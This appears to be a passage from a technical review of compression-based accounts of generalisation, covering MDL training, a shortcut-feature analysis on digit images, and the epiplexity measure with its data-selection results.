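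Part of MDL's advantage came from letting the search enlarge the networks. For simple matched brackets, the L1 and L2 networks had test losses 7.5% and 10.7% above the optimum when the search could enlarge them, but 1.1% and 1.2% above it when the search could change only the weights. MDL's loss stayed 0.1% above the optimum. The test set contained every string up to a length limit, weighted by its probability under the grammar, so it included rare strings that the training sample might have missed, but they came from the same grammar.

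Abudy and colleagues also applied gradient descent to the correct networks for three of the languages. Test loss rose whether they used L1, L2 or no penalty, but they could not include MDL in this comparison. Lan and colleagues had earlier used genetic search with MDL to learn several such languages perfectly, but the search failed on a language with two kinds of brackets.

Shaw and colleagues wanted a description length that gradient descent can minimise. In their proof, a transformer simulates a general-purpose computer, with the program stored in extra tokens at the start of the input. The code for the weights is then as long as the program plus a constant, however large the network is. The differentiable version uses a bits-back code with a prior that encourages groups of weights to cluster around a few shared values. Their compression guarantee applies only to the best possible weights.

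They tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, and the test used longer strings.

| Starting weights | Objective | Code for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 100% |

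The hand-built solution's code is about 3,000 times shorter than the code for the solution the optimiser found. In a smaller network where optimisation failed in the same way, Shaw and colleagues found that the learned prior had collapsed to a single peak, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. They suggest this collapse is one cause of the failure. The experiment doesn't rule out an even shorter solution that fits the training data but fails on longer strings.

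### When the best code uses a shortcut

A shortcut need not fit the training data perfectly. In a two-part code for N labels, the total length is

L(rule) + N × (average log loss of the rule),

so a short rule with some errors can beat a longer, better one when N is small. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses this trade-off to predict which features of an image a network will rely on.

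The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In the first dataset, the digit's shape determines the label, and its colour agrees with the label for 75% of images. A rule based on colour therefore leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while a perfect rule based on shape leaves none. In the second dataset, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape leaves 0.61 bits. Each image also has one of 100 watermarks, and the watermark and colour together determine the label exactly, even when it has been flipped. A classifier that relied on colour and watermarks would make mistakes on data from a source where their relation to the label was different.

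Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe, the shape rule 2,100 and the watermark rule 8,100. The table gives the total code lengths in bits.

| Images | First dataset, colour | First dataset, shape | Second dataset, shape | Second dataset, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 911 | 2,100 | 2,710 | 8,100 |
| 5,000 | 4,156 | 2,100 | 5,149 | 8,100 |
| 20,000 | 16,326 | 2,100 | 14,297 | 8,100 |

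In the first dataset, the best code switches from colour to shape at 2,000/0.81, or about 2,470 images, so more data makes the classifier more robust to a change of source. In the second, it switches from shape to watermarks at about 9,840 images, so more data makes the classifier less robust.

The switching point also depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If colour agreed with the label for 90% of images, the first switch would come at about 4,260 images. A shortcut that always agrees, like the ones Yang and colleagues planted, leaves zero bits per label to encode, so the code for the true rule never becomes shorter than the code for the shortcut.

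To test the theory, the researchers trained small networks on different numbers of images. They measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

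The prediction depends on training, because the researchers estimated each rule's description length by training the same kind of network on one feature at a time and adding up its excess prequential loss. A rule therefore counts as short if the network learns it from few examples. The results fit a preference for short descriptions, but they would also fit a simpler account in which networks rely on whatever they learn fastest, provided it predicts the labels well enough.

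### Structure that takes computation to find

Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity measures how much computation it takes to find a regularity. A pseudorandom generator, for example, expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's entropy is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But someone without the seed can't predict the output in any realistic amount of time.

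Finzi and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore limit the running time. Among all the probabilistic programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is the whole dataset. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable for an observer with that much time.

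They prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy close to its full length and nearly constant epiplexity. The theorem applies to programs whose running time grows at most as a power of the length. An observer limited to this much time has almost nothing to learn from the output, although a short program produced it.

Other short programs produce data with plenty to learn. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule updates each cell in a row based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates. The transformers learned to do this quickly with rule 15 and made no progress with rule 30, so the epiplexity was low in both cases. With rule 54 the loss kept falling throughout training, so the epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and take the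 same amount of computation.

Epiplexity depends on the observer's resources as well as the data. In another experiment with rule 54, one model predicted the final state directly, while another could work through the intermediate states. Above a certain amount of computation, the second model suddenly compressed the data better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think it had learned to simulate the rule step by step, which takes a shorter program but more time. With less computation, a model has to learn many separate facts about the patterns the rule creates.

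### Does epiplexity predict transfer?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with high epiplexity give a model more structure to reuse on new tasks. They aim to select data whose best model is long, whereas MDL takes the data as given and selects a short model.

Their most direct evidence comes from chess. They trained one model on games written as the moves followed by the final board, and another on games with the final board first. Entropy is the same for both orders. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to infer how the game reached its final position. After further training on new tasks, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was much better at judging how far ahead a player was.

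Epiplexity also fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. With the same limit on computation, text had the highest epiplexity of the datasets compared. More than 99% of the information in a collection of small images was random to the models.

The evidence on selecting text is weaker. Finzi and colleagues showed that ADO, an existing method that favours sources of text whose loss is falling quickly, raised both epiplexity and performance on new tasks. The data came from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, later found that training only on the Pile's largest part, ordinary web text, gave better results than ADO. The earlier improvement may therefore reflect how much web text ADO selected.

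Su and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, describe its hypothesis about transfer as "largely untested". They trained separate models on the five largest parts of the Pile and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks. With only five points, this correlation is barely significant. They then selected data from a more balanced collection to maximise epiplexity directly. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks with this selection, compared with 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% without selection.

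*PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides a larger comparison, with 26 programs that generate synthetic training data. Models were trained first on this data and then on Wikipedia text. Higher epiplexity went with better predictions of new Wikipedia text (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.64), while the final loss on the synthetic data was almost unrelated to how well the models predicted that text. Epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for good programs, the final program led to better predictions than an earlier one with higher epiplexity.

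Epiplexity is also hard to measure. The simplest estimate, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, is a difference between two upper bounds and so is not a bound. The teacher–student estimate is more rigorous because it uses an explicit code for the model, but it typically takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. *Requential Coding* (2026) develops this code further. The area is usually several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. There is also little theory about how much epiplexity data can have. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is far slower than their estimates for natural data suggest.

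Even if epiplexity could be measured exactly, a high value would not guarantee transfer, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to the new task. In the watermarked digits example, the best code switches from the shape rule to the longer watermark rule once there are enough images. The epiplexity of the labels then rises, but the resulting classifier does worse on images from elsewhere.
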